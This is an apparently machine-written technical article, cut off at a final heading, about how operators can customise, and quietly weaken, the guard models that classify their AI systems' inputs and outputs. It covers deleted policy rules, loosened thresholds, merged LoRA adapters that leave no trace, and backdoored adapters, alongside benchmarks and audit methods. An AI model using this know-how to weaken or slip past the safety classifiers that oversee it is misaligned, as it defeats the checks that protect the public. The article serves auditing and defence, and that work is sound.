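# Integrity risks when operators can customize the safety models that police their own systems

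## Guard models and the ways operators change them

A guard model, or guard, is an AI model that classifies the inputs, outputs or actions of another AI system as allowed or not allowed. Companies place guards around chatbots and AI agents because the main model's training to refuse harmful requests is imperfect. The operator is the organisation that runs the system, and the vendor is the organisation that trained and supplied the main model or the guard. An operator can often alter the guard that checks its own system by rewriting the guard's rules, changing the score at which it blocks, adding a small file of weights or training it further. Most of these changes are ordinary product work, but some weaken the guard, by mistake or on purpose, and people outside the operator may have no way to notice.

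*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes an early open guard from Meta. Meta took the 7-billion-parameter version of its language model Llama 2 and trained it further on conversations that its staff had labelled under six headings, including violence, criminal planning and self-harm. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes a guard built at the Allen Institute for AI and partner universities. For each exchange, it judges whether the user's prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the main model refused. IBM's guard, described in *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024), also checks whether an answer is faithful to the documents the system retrieved. Anyone can download the weights of all three.

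### The path of a request

Suppose a bank runs its customer chatbot on Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes what happens when a customer asks a question. The service first checks the question against every policy the bank has configured, in parallel to save time. If a check fails, the customer gets a stock message and the service discards the main model's work. If the question passes, the service checks the main model's answer too, then delivers it unchanged, replaces it with the stock message, or masks sensitive details such as names and email addresses.

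A guard model can flag content without blocking it. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* recommends trying out a new configuration in the "detect" setting, in which the guard reports what it finds but lets the content through. Other systems escalate flagged content for further review. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes an internal system in which small, fast classifiers pick out content in risky fields and a slower reasoning model reviews it, sometimes after the user has already received the answer.

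Inside each check, a guard of this type is a language model answering a fixed question. Granite Guardian's prompt tells the model its role, supplies the text to check and a definition of the risk, and asks for "Yes" or "No". The software reads the verdict from the model's first word, and it can also read how strongly the model favoured that word. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, write out the calculation for their own guard. If u and s are the raw scores for the words "unsafe" and "safe", the probability of a violation is

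p = e^u / (e^s + e^u)

and the guard flags the text when p is at least as large as a threshold τ. Only the gap between the two scores matters, since p = 1 / (1 + e^−(u−s)). At τ = 0.5 the guard flags whatever scores higher as "unsafe" than as "safe".

### What an operator can change

The guard configuration is everything that determines the guard model's verdict: the base weights, any adapter, the prompt template, the policy, the threshold and the code that reads the output.

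| Part | Who can normally change it | Trace of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Policy text and categories | Product or safety staff; anyone with administrator rights in the cloud account | Audit log or saved version for a hosted guard; request logs, if the policy travels with each request |
| Threshold | The same people, sometimes within limits the vendor sets | The same records, showing one altered number |
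| Prompt template | Engineers who deploy the guard | Source-code history; nothing in the weights |
| Adapter | Engineers who can train or load models | A separate file, until someone merges it into the base weights |
| All the weights (full fine-tuning) | Engineers with a downloadable guard and training hardware | A new weight file, which differs throughout from the old one |
| Code that reads the verdict | Application developers | Source-code and deployment history; the guard itself stays the same |

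The policy is the easiest part of a guard model to change, and changing it can have a large effect. Llama Guard takes its list of forbidden categories as part of its input. To make it respect that list, Inan and colleagues took training examples that violated a category, deleted the category from the prompt and changed the correct answer to "safe". An operator who removes a category therefore gets "safe" verdicts on that kind of content from a guard that is working as designed. Newer guards such as gpt-oss-safeguard and DynaGuard accept whole policies written in the operator's own words. Ant Group's *SingGuard* (2026) notes that its guard may label a risk safe if the active policy leaves it out, and describes training it on examples where a narrower rule or an added exemption changes the correct label from "unsafe" to "safe".

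Published scores for Google's ShieldGemma-9B suggest how much a guard's set-up can matter. On the same OpenAI moderation test, Padhi and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.23, while Wang and Li list 0.82. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is lowered by both missed violations and wrong flags. The gap is probably because Padhi and colleagues gave the guard only one policy, "Dangerous Content", while the test covers eight categories, including sexual content and harassment. A different threshold may also have contributed.

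An operator can change a threshold just by supplying a new number. Wang and Li's system accepts a new threshold and a new list of categories with every request. Some vendors limit these changes. Microsoft lets operators choose the severity at which its Azure OpenAI filters block content, but they need its approval to turn the filters off or reduce them to annotations. Only customers Microsoft has approved can delete certain other controls.

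Mistakes in the template or in the code that reads the guard's answer can undo a good guard. IBM warns that any departure from Granite Guardian's prescribed template may lead to unexpected and possibly unsafe output. IBM's sample code for a later version looks for a "yes" or "no" between two tags and returns an empty value if it finds neither, so the application's developer has to decide whether an empty value means "block" or "let through". Granite Guardian answers "yes" when the risk is present, and code that took "yes" for approval would invert every verdict. Ready-made wrappers such as Mozilla.ai's *GraniteGuardian* add another layer of code between the guard and the application. The operator can also ignore the result. OpenAI says developers decide "how, if at all" to use the conclusions of gpt-oss-safeguard.

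Changes to the weights are harder to inspect than any of these, since nobody can read a weight file like a policy. Further training can accidentally damage a guard. An adapter from an outside source can also carry a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal.

### Why a small adapter can reverse a verdict

An adapter is a small file of added weights that changes a base model's behaviour. The usual kind is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced at Microsoft. Each layer of a neural network multiplies its input by large matrices of weights. LoRA leaves such a matrix W frozen and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds:

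W' = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Each holds 65,536 numbers, so the adapter for this matrix holds 131,072, or about 0.8% as many as W. Hu and colleagues achieved a much larger saving with GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, cutting the file they had to store for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

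Although the file is small, it can alter every entry of W, because BA multiplied out is also a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. The low rank limits only the number of independent directions in which the layer's output can move, here sixteen. A guard's verdict depends on the gap between two scores, which is a single direction. If a guard gives a text a 90% probability of being unsafe, the gap u − s is about 2.2, and any change that lowers it by more than that changes the verdict to "safe" at a threshold of 0.5. An adapter spread over dozens of layers can produce such a shift in many places.

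Hu and colleagues' measurements on ordinary language tasks are consistent with this. On two test sets, adapters of rank one did about as well as adapters of rank 64, provided they covered at least two kinds of weight matrix. In one layer of GPT-3, the rank-four update amplified certain features that the base model had already learned but gave little weight, by a factor of about 21.5. None of these experiments involved a guard, so we can't infer from them how easily one can be subverted. But they do mean that we can't judge an adapter's effect by its size.

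Adapters can also become hard to detect. Training normally starts with B at zero, so a new adapter has no effect at first. When training ends, the operator can store W' as a single matrix so that the system runs no slower than before. *BaLoRA* (2026), a variant of the method, describes the same start and merging. The merge leaves no adapter file to examine. A reviewer who has the original W can subtract it from W' to recover the change, but one who has only the merged weights cannot tell that an adapter was ever there.

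### Misses and false alarms

A guard's miss rate is the share of violating items it lets through, and its false alarm rate is the share of permitted items it flags. Rao and colleagues measured something close to both in a working system. They put several guards around a chatbot, Tulu 2, and sent it 2,000 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, all worded in the roundabout style of attempts to trick a model. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

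| Guard | Harmful prompts answered (of 2,000) | Miss rate | Harmless prompts refused (of 250) | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,596 | 79.8% | 0 | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 1,062 | 53.1% | 2 | 0.8% |
| Aegis-Guard, permissive version | 654 | 32.7% | 9 | 3.6% |
| Aegis-Guard, defensive version | 248 | 12.4% | 40 | 16.0% |
| WildGuard | 48 | 2.4% | 1 | 0.4% |

These figures are for the whole system, so they slightly overstate how well the guards perform. The chatbot refused 404 of the harmful prompts without a guard. Llama Guard 2 let through about two thirds of the 1,596 that the chatbot would have answered. WildGuard's result is also partly due to its training data, some of which its makers produced with the same method that produced the test prompts.

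Padhi and colleagues found that, on a broader collection of public test sets, the larger Granite Guardian missed 26.5% of harmful items and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 missed 39.3%. Even a guard that no operator has modified can therefore miss many harmful items, so a high miss rate in deployment does not prove that someone weakened the guard.

### Reasons to customize, and who pays for mistakes

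Operators have good reasons to change a guard. A vendor cannot foresee the needs of every specialist field. In Wang and Li's examples, a financial firm may care most about leaked data and fraudulent advice, while a creative-writing site may want to switch off a filter for political content. Laws and norms also differ between countries, and a guard may not cover the languages an operator needs. IBM, for example, trained and tested Granite Guardian only on English. One user's model card on the hosting service FriendliAI shows one way to fill such gaps, with a rank-16 adapter that turns a general IBM model into an input guard for banking in English, Hindi, Tamil, Telugu and Bengali. The card is the developer's own account, and the developer acknowledges that uneven test data make the accuracy figures for each language harder to interpret.

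Excessive blocking is probably the most common complaint. Rao and colleagues give the example of a programmer who asks how to kill a Python process (a running program) and is told that the system can't help with violence. An operator that loosens its guard model to prevent such refusals is improving its product.

But the operator's interests differ from the public's. False alarms hurt the operator directly by annoying customers and taking up staff time for reviews. On Bedrock, AWS also charges the operator for the main model's answer when the guard blocks it. A miss may harm someone else, such as the target of fraud or harassment that the system helped to write. The operator may still face lawsuits or bad press, but only if someone traces the harm back to it.

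High message volume makes this conflict worse. If the rates in the table held for a service that receives 100,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful messages a day, moving from the defensive to the permissive Aegis-Guard would cut wrongful refusals from 16,000 a day to 3,600 but raise the number of harmful requests answered from 124 to 327. Real false alarm rates should be lower, because most harmless messages look nothing like an attack, but with proportions like these, an operator watching its complaints would be tempted to switch.

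The same conflict appears in the choice of threshold. Suppose that a false alarm does harm F, a miss does harm M, and the guard's score p is a true probability. Blocking a text then does (1 − p)F of harm on average and letting it through does pM, so blocking does less harm when p exceeds F / (F + M). If a miss does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the best threshold for everyone together is 0.1. An operator that bears all the harm of a false alarm but only a ninth of the harm of a miss does best at 0.5. It would let through every text that scores between 0.1 and 0.5, and its setting would look unremarkable because Wang and Li label 0.5 "medium".

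### Accuracy, integrity and the causes of a weakened guard

A guard is accurate if it classifies well. It has integrity if the guard in use is the one that was approved, changed only by those entitled to change it, however well it classifies. If an engineer changes a guard without permission, it loses integrity even if its miss rate falls. Integrity can be harder to judge in hosted services. AWS updates the models behind its guardrails automatically and recommends that customers keep testing, so a bank may be running a guard that it never tested. Whether that is a breach of integrity depends on whether the bank's approval covered the vendor's updates.

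A guard may get weaker through honest error, deliberate weakening by the operator, or tampering by a third party. In the text of their paper, Wang and Li use "high" sensitivity for the setting that catches the most, but in their formulas the threshold with the subscript "high" is 0.7, which catches the least. An administrator could easily confuse the two and loosen the guard while meaning to tighten it. An operator tired of complaints could make the same change on purpose, and so could an intruder with a stolen password.

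Records help to tell these apart, but only partly. AWS's *CreateGuardrailVersion* describes a command that saves a snapshot of a guard's configuration, which can be compared with later versions to see what changed. To help identify who made the change, Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Guardrail Deleted or Weakened* describes an alert that searches Amazon's audit log every five minutes for commands that delete or edit a guard. The alert fires on any successful edit, whether it strengthens or weakens the guard, so a person has to review the details, check that the account had the right to manage guards, and find a matching approved change request. An intruder will usually fail that check, but an operator that has decided to weaken its own guard can approve the request itself, and the log will then show an authorised change.

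## Tests of guards that follow an operator's written policy

An authorised change can be as simple as a new policy. Some guards can apply written rules that were not part of their training, and since 2025 several research groups have measured how accurately they do so. Those tests do not evaluate the policy itself, so an operator learns little about the quality of its own policy from a guard's good score.

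### Policy and content go in together

A guard with fixed categories learns during training what counts as a violation, and it returns verdicts under categories the vendor chose. A policy-following guard receives the operator's rules and the text in the same prompt, and it should judge the text by those rules alone. *RePolicy* (2026), a study of guards for AI agents, puts WildGuard, ShieldGemma, Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard in the first group and DynaGuard and Granite Guardian in the second. This division is slightly imprecise, because Llama Guard reads its list of categories from the prompt. But as *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) points out, Meta trained and tested each version within a single list, which had six categories at first and thirteen later.

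*DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) uses Air Canada to illustrate the need for guards that follow an operator's written policy. The airline was legally responsible for refunds that its chatbot had offered by mistake. A guard that looks for violence and hate speech would have let those offers through.

Let P be the policy, a list of rules, and let x be the text. Let V(P, x) be the set of rules in P that x violates. The correct verdict is "unsafe" if V(P, x) contains at least one rule and "safe" if it is empty. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding et al., 2026) defines the guard's task in almost the same way. In its illustration, an AI agent carries out the same request with the same tool call and the same result under two policies, but the correct verdict differs because only one policy prohibits the action.

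### How accurately guards apply a policy

OpenAI released its policy-following guard, gpt-oss-safeguard, in two sizes in October 2025. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes an internal test in which the guard received several policies at once for each text. An answer counted as correct only if its labels matched the reference labels under every policy. The larger version was correct on 46.3% of texts and the smaller on 43.6%. OpenAI's in-house guard scored 52.2%, its general model gpt-5-thinking 43.2%, and the two models from which it built gpt-oss-safeguard about 32%.

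These numbers sound worse than they are, because a guard that judged each policy independently and was right 92.6% of the time would get all ten of ten policies right in only about 46% of cases. OpenAI does not give the number of policies per text or separate misses from false alarms, so readers cannot calculate a miss rate from the 46.3% figure. On two older public test sets, where each text has a single label, both versions had F1 scores of about 0.8.

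Hoover and colleagues, at the University of Maryland and the bank Capital One, built a public test called DynaBench. Its 543 cases are conversations between a user and a chatbot, each with its own policy. Half of the policies have ten or more rules, and the longest has 91. The rules cover topics such as discounts, returns, medical privacy and tone, and none of them appears in the training data. Some policies reverse the usual expectations, for instance by explicitly allowing anatomical terms in a medical setting.

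Guards with fixed categories did badly on this test. WildGuard had an F1 of 0.21 and Llama Guard 3 had 0.13, though WildGuard averaged 0.80 on six ordinary safety tests. Hoover and colleagues could test Llama Guard only by adding a category called "Policy Violations" and explaining in it that breaking any listed rule was unsafe. This setup is very different from how Meta trained the model. The 8-billion-parameter version of their own guard, DynaGuard, scored 0.73, slightly above the general model GPT-4o-mini at 0.70.

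Most of the difference comes from training data. A small general model scored 0.33 on DynaBench when the team trained it only on ordinary safety examples, and 0.75 when they trained it only on DynaBench's training examples. The second version was worse at recognising ordinary harms, scoring 0.68 on WildGuard's test against 0.80 for the first. The labels look sound, but human annotators reviewed only 25 of the 543 test cases, agreeing with 96% of the labels.

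Feng and colleagues published a harder test in September 2026. It covers conversations and the actions of AI agents, under policies of 1 to 100 rules. Half of its 1,000 cases contain a violation. They ran their own guard, AdaGuard, along with several others on this test and DynaBench. The counts below are calculated from their percentages, and an answer in an invalid format counts as an error.

| Guard | Misses, AdaGuard test (of 500) | False alarms, AdaGuard test (of 500) | Misses, DynaBench (of 267) | False alarms, DynaBench (of 276) |
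|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard-8B | 89 | 16 | 67 | 59 |
| DynaGuard-8B | 135 | 224 | 83 | 25 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 208 | 67 | 25 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 369 | 42 | 261 | 0 |

AdaGuard and DynaGuard were each more accurate than the other on the test their own developers built. GPT-5.2, a general model, missed 6% of violations on one test and 25% on the other, so an operator can't assume a published miss rate will hold under its own rules. Qwen3Guard also received the policy, but it still applied its fixed categories and missed nearly all the violations in DynaBench.

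AdaGuard-8B remained accurate on long policies. It was right in 88.4% of cases when the policy had 51 to 100 rules, although long and short policies were tested on different cases, so the comparison is loose. It was worse at identifying which rules were violated than at detecting a violation. It gave exactly the right set of rules in 77.1% of all cases, but that figure includes the 484 permitted cases where the right answer was "none". It named the right set in only 287 of the 500 violating cases.

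*ADAGUARD* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026), published a month later, describes a similarly named guard from Capital One that gives a separate verdict for each policy and decides for each one whether to reason at length first. The researchers held back 20 categories of content from training and tested the guard on policies for those categories. It reached an F1 of 0.88, against 0.87 for the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model at its lowest reasoning effort and 0.80 for DynaGuard-8B. WildGuard scored 0.78, far above its 0.21 on DynaBench, probably because the researchers derived their policies from public safety datasets, so many of them restate harms that WildGuard's fixed categories already cover. A guard with fixed categories therefore loses little performance when an operator's rules resemble those of other operators.

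Real policies also contain exceptions and conditions, which DynaBench hardly tests. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *SafePyramid* that many DynaBench rules, such as "Never use emojis", have little to do with safety. Their test, built at ByteDance and the University of Melbourne, pairs each of 1,000 conversations with three policies of increasing difficulty. The first has rules that a guard can check separately. The second adds exceptions that waive a rule and conditions that tighten one. The third states the same kinds of rule in invented terms that the policy defines, so the guard can't rely on what it learned in training. The table shows how often each model named all the violated rules and no others.

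| Model and method | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| DynaGuard-8B, one rule at a time | 6.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

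These percentages don't measure how often a guard would block a conversation, because the average conversation violates about six rules and finding any one of them is enough to block it. The errors matter when a text violates a single rule, or when the operator treats some violations more seriously than others. Zhang and colleagues found that exceptions caused most of the errors on the second kind of policy. Models often applied an exception because one phrase seemed to fit, although the rest of the conversation ruled the exception out. On those policies, gpt-oss-safeguard performed much better when it checked one rule at a time, with the related exceptions and conditions already gathered, but the operator then pays for a separate check of every rule.

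An operator with many policies also has to pick the right one for each text. *Jev-Guard* (2026) describes a guard that first searches a tree of policies for the one that applies and then judges the text under it. On 7,033 cases, the guard's verdicts were 93.7% accurate and its policy choices were 93.1% accurate. If the guard chooses the wrong policy, it may correctly apply that policy to a text the policy wasn't meant for.

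### Deleting the violated rule

The most revealing experiment on a guard's integrity comes from Johns Hopkins University. In *LPG* (Latent Policy Guardrail), Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tested guards with the kind of relabelling that Meta had used to train Llama Guard. They deleted only the rules that a text violated, kept the rest of the policy, and changed the correct verdict to "safe".

That relabelling follows from the definition of the task. If a text x violates only rule r, then V(P, x) = {r}. Once the operator deletes r, the set is empty and the correct verdict is "safe", even though the text could do the same harm as before. A guard that follows its policy perfectly therefore misses every harm that the policy leaves out. Its benchmark score will not fall, because the correct answers change with the policy.

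Existing guards do not follow their policies perfectly. After the deletion, Qwen3-4B, a small general model, changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases, and a version that reasons first did so in 82%. DynaGuard-8B did so in only 36%. Li and colleagues treat this as a defect, and it is a defect in following policy, because DynaGuard seems to judge partly by what a text looks like and partly by where a rule appears in the list.

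But the same defect partly protects people whom the text might harm, since the guard went on flagging text that its policy no longer prohibited. If an operator quietly dropped a rule against fraud, the guard might still block some fraud. It would be unwise to count on this, because the deleted rules probably came from DynaBench, where many concern sales or style, and the result may not carry over to dangerous content. And when Li and colleagues withheld the whole policy, all three models labelled almost everything "safe", which brought their F1 below 0.06.

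Developers are also working to remove the defect. Feng and colleagues trained AdaGuard on pairs of examples in which the agent's behaviour stays the same and only a permission, condition or exception in the policy changes. *SingGuard* describes a test set with 500 examples for each of four cases: content that stays safe under the new rules, stays unsafe, becomes safe or becomes unsafe. Its guard averaged 74% accuracy when rules changed, compared with 65% for a general model of similar size. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) applies the same idea to images and scores whether a guard changes its verdict on the same image when a new policy requires it. As guards improve on such tests, the public's protection will depend more on the policies operators write.

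An operator can also open a gap in a policy by adding text. An exception that waives a rule removes it from V(P, x), as deleting the rule would, but a reviewer may mistake the exception for a harmless refinement. "Do not give medical doses, except to health professionals" is a sensible rule for a hospital. On a public website, anyone can claim to be a nurse, so the exception allows most of the answers that the rule appears to block.

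### Weak policies and misapplied policies

A harmful text can get past a guard because the policy lacks the necessary rule or because the guard misapplies a rule that is there. Suppose that the operator's policy covers a share c of everything that a sound policy would prohibit. Let m be the guard's miss rate on the part that the policy covers, and let s be the share of the uncovered part that the guard flags anyway. The overall miss rate is then

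(1 − c)(1 − s) + cm

Suppose, for illustration, that an operator's policy covers 70% of what a sound policy would prohibit (c = 0.7), and that the guard misses 10% of the covered text (m = 0.1) and flags none of the uncovered text (s = 0). The guard then misses 37% of what a sound policy would prohibit, though its miss rate on a benchmark would be 10%. Reducing m to 0 would only lower the total to 30%. If the guard instead kept its 10% miss rate on covered text but flagged half of the uncovered text, the total would be 22%, so in this example a guard that follows its policy less strictly protects people better.

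The benchmarks above measure only m and the matching false alarm rate. Their correct labels come from the same policy that the guard receives, which in effect sets c to 1. An operator could delete half the rules in its policy, run the same kind of test and get a similar score.

A test could penalize a guard for rules missing from its written policy by scoring every verdict against a complete policy, even when the guard hadn't seen it. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used this design for a different purpose. The models it tested predict whether an agent's actions will break a safety rule. In some runs the model saw the full rules for the task, and in others it saw only rules extracted from training examples or, for household tasks, general safety advice. The scoring rules stayed the same, so a risk that the supplied text left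 out still counted. But nobody wrote those shorter texts as a policy for a real product, so they can't stand in for the policies that operators use.

None of these studies measures how well operators write their own policies. Researchers wrote the rules for DynaBench's test set, and language models wrote those for SafePyramid. OpenAI used its internal policies for one of its public tests. A specialist team has had years to refine those policies, and they may be much better than a typical operator's. To estimate c, researchers would have to collect policies from working products, ask people who had not seen the policies to label a sample of messages for harm, and count the harmful messages that break no rule. The labellers would have to agree on what a sound policy prohibits, which is difficult because operators have legitimate reasons to differ.

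### Category switches and sensitivity settings

Operators can create the same gaps by changing settings, without writing any policy text. In OpenGuardrails, which Wang and Li describe, each request includes a short configuration file that lists the active categories. The software uses this file to adjust the guard's prompt and how it interprets the scores. Switching off a category has the same effect as deleting a rule, whereas changing a threshold affects only the verdicts on texts that score between the old and new thresholds. Both settings can vary between requests, so a reviewer who checks only the defaults may never see the settings used for a particular message.

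Qwen3Guard has a simpler control. It labels some texts "controversial", and the operator chooses whether to treat them all as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). Wang and Li list the scores of the 8-billion-parameter version in both modes. On ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot, its F1 was 0.69 in strict mode and 0.83 in loose mode. On Aegis, another set, it was 0.91 in strict mode and 0.76 in loose mode. The averages over six sets were almost equal, at 0.839 and 0.843. Each mode suits a different definition of harm, and an operator could defend either with a published score.

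A looser threshold can look like an improvement. Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests, 50 of which violate its policy.

| Setting | Violations caught | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 45 | 5 | 95 | 90.0% | 0.47 |
| Looser | 30 | 20 | 19 | 96.1% | 0.61 |

The looser setting cuts the false alarm rate from 10% to 2% but raises the miss rate from 10% to 40%. Staff review 49 flagged requests instead of 140. Accuracy and F1 both go up, even though four times as many violations get through. The change prevents 76 false alarms but adds 15 misses, so it does more harm than good if a miss is more than about five times as harmful as a false alarm.

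Accuracy can mislead in actual tests too. Zhao and colleagues found models that missed many of the risky actions but still had fairly high accuracy, because most actions were harmless and the models classified those correctly. An operator that reports a guard's performance should give the miss rate and the false alarm rate separately.

### The case for custom policies

Supporters of custom policies say people can read them, correct them quickly and use them in an audit. Zhang and colleagues argue that written rules make the criteria for a verdict transparent and traceable. Li and colleagues add that when a guard cites the rule behind each verdict, an operator can fix a bad rule without retraining.

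A readable policy makes omissions easier to find. Anyone with access to it can see, for instance, that it has no rule about stalking. Predicting the guard's verdicts from the text is harder, so the guard still has to be tested. When Li and colleagues reordered the rules without changing their wording, DynaGuard-8B's accuracy on one test fell from 81.7% to 74.2%.

Operators can correct a policy quickly, but the corrections don't always work. An operator that deleted a rule to stop false alarms would often have found that DynaGuard still flagged the same texts. One that added exceptions to a long policy for gpt-oss-safeguard would have run into the difficulties that Zhang and colleagues measured. OpenAI suggests that a dedicated classifier may be worth training for the most complex risks, because one trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard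 using a written policy. Training a classifier takes much longer than editing a rule, however. Someone who wants to weaken the guard can also edit its rules quickly, which is one reason to consider minimum rules that an operator cannot remove.

A guard's explanation of its verdict is weak evidence for an audit. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's written reasoning can include invented content that does not reflect the policy it received, and Feng and colleagues rewarded AdaGuard's answers in training without checking whether its explanations were factually correct.

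An auditor can learn more by repeating the check. If the operator has recorded which version of the policy was in force, the auditor can rerun the guard on the same text, with and without the rule it cited, and see whether the verdict changes. An auditor who suspects a gap in the policy can write the missing rule, rerun the guard on a sample of past messages, and have people review any newly flagged messages. This gives a rough count of what the gap let through, without retraining the guard.

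## Experiments on accidental damage from fine-tuning a guard

Fine-tuning a guard, or training it further on new data, changes its weights, whereas giving it a new policy does not. Those changes can alter its verdicts on subjects that the new data never mention. An operator that trains a guard on banking conversations could unknowingly make it worse at recognising threats. Researchers testing for this accidental damage got very different results. Training on harmless general data seemed to disable one guard completely, while training on safety data left another almost as accurate as before.

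### Three guards trained on harmless examples

*When Safety Geometry Collapses* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) reports the worst damage. The researchers trained the 2-billion-parameter Granite Guardian 3.0, the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, each on 2,000 random examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with answers. Each guard got a rank-8 LoRA adapter and three passes through the data, or about 190 updates of the adapter's weights.

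Before and after training, the researchers sent each guard 20 harmful prompts and used keywords to classify each reply as a refusal, a harmful answer or neither. They also tested a remedy, described below. The counts in the table are calculated from the researchers' percentages.

| Guard | Version | Refusals | Harmful answers | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | Original | 17 | 0 | 3 |
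| | Trained on Alpaca | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| | Trained with the remedy | 15 | 1 | 4 |
| WildGuard | Original | 7 | 0 | 13 |
| | Trained on Alpaca | 1 | 1 | 18 |
| | Trained with the remedy | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| Llama Guard | Original | 1 | 1 | 18 |
| | Trained on Alpaca | 3 | 2 | 15 |
| | Trained with the remedy | 5 | 2 | 13 |

Granite Guardian's refusal rate fell from 85% to 0% and WildGuard's from 35% to 5%, but Llama Guard's rose from 5% to 15%.

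### What changed inside the guards

Each layer of a language model turns a text into a list of numbers called activations. WildGuard's layers use 4,096 numbers, so we can picture each prompt as a point in 4,096-dimensional space. If a guard can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, the two kinds should occupy different regions of that space.

Hossain and colleagues recorded these points for 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts, with some repeats. They then picked out 32 directions in each layer they examined, which they call the safety subspace. The main direction runs from the average harmless point to the average harmful point, and the method gives it extra weight. The others are those along which prompts of the same kind differ most, so some of them probably reflect topic or wording more than harm.

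The researchers used centred kernel alignment (CKA) to compare a guard before and after training. CKA measures the similarity between every pair of prompts as represented in each version of the guard, then scores how well the two sets of similarities agree. A score of 1 means that the prompts have the same arrangement in both versions, and 0 means that the arrangements are unrelated. Training can move every prompt's representation a long way without lowering CKA much, provided the representations keep their positions relative to each other.

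Granite Guardian's CKA fell to 0.00 in its last layer, and the distance between its average harmful and average harmless points fell from 12.19 to 0.00. About 77% of the movement was along the 32 directions. Hossain and colleagues explain this with a "specialization hypothesis", which holds that a guard concentrates its representation of harm in a few directions. They argue that this makes the guard efficient but brittle, because training that disturbs those directions destroys most of its ability at once. They contrast Granite Guardian's 85-point fall with the fall of about 55 points that Qi and colleagues reported for general models in 2023.

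That comparison supports the hypothesis only weakly, because the models and tests were different. A fairer experiment would give the same training to a guard and the general model it was built from. Results from the other two guards also fit poorly with the claim that these internal measurements predict behaviour. CKA fell to 0.83 in both, yet WildGuard refused less often and Llama Guard more often. Training even left WildGuard's harmful and harmless points slightly better separated relative to their spread.

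The zeros for Granite Guardian may also be the result of a numerical error while training or loading the model. Such an error could make the model represent every prompt identically, which would produce much the same measurements. A second run could help rule this out, but Hossain and colleagues don't report one.

### A penalty on movement in safety-relevant directions

The remedy, Fisher-Weighted Safety Subspace Regularization, adds a penalty during training whenever the guard's activations move along the 32 directions.

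1. Before training, compute the 32 directions from the original guard and keep them fixed.
2. At each training step, run some of the harmful and harmless prompts through both the original guard and the one in training.
3. Measure how far the activations have moved along each direction, multiply by a weight for that direction, and add up the squares.
4. Add this penalty to the ordinary training loss, so that training has to balance the new task against staying in place.

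In symbols, training minimises

L = L_task + λ · E[ Σ ‖ w ⊙ U(h_new − h_old) ‖² ]

Here h_old and h_new are the activations of the original and the trained guard in one layer, U picks out the 32 directions, w holds their weights, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The sum is over the layers, E is the average over the prompts, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The weights are meant to protect the most sensitive directions. Hossain and colleagues compute them from the average squared activation along each direction, so they measure how active a direction is rather than how much the output would change if training disturbed it. The paper nevertheless describes the weights as an approximation of Fisher information, a standard measure of how strongly a model's output depends on a quantity.

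The strength λ starts at 0.1 and is supposed to grow when the two training goals conflict. Every 20 steps, the method compares the change that would most improve the task with the change that would most reduce the penalty. Their cosine similarity s is 1 if the two changes point the same way and −1 if they are opposed. After smoothing, the published update rule amounts to

λ ← λ(1 − 0.025s)

Each adjustment therefore changes λ by at most 2.5%. With about nine adjustments in 190 steps, λ could only have ended between roughly 0.08 and 0.125. Adjusting λ can't have contributed much to the results.

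The remedy brought Granite Guardian's refusals back to 75% and its CKA to 0.98. WildGuard's refusals recovered to 20%, well short of the original 35%, and Llama Guard's rose to 25%. The distance between Granite Guardian's average harmful and harmless points returned to 11.36, 93% of its original value. A plot in Hossain and colleagues' published version shows a smaller recovery, with a distance of 20.39 before training, 0.04 after it and 2.80 with the remedy. The plot is probably a two-dimensional projection, which would explain why its distances differ.

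Hossain and colleagues give no figures for how well any guard learned the new task. This is a serious gap because a penalty that stopped the guard from learning anything would also preserve its refusals. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) measured the trade-off between learning and safety for SafeLoRA, a related remedy for general models. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached 74.1% accuracy on science questions with ordinary adapters but at most 69.9% with SafeLoRA.

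Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) doubt that safety has directions of its own. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, they studied five open models and found that the directions that strengthened safe behaviour also strengthened useful behaviour in general. If the same is true of guards, a penalty that protects safety will also limit the customization the operator wants. But guards may be an exception, as the specialization hypothesis implies, because they do little except judge safety.

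### Why refusals say little about a guard

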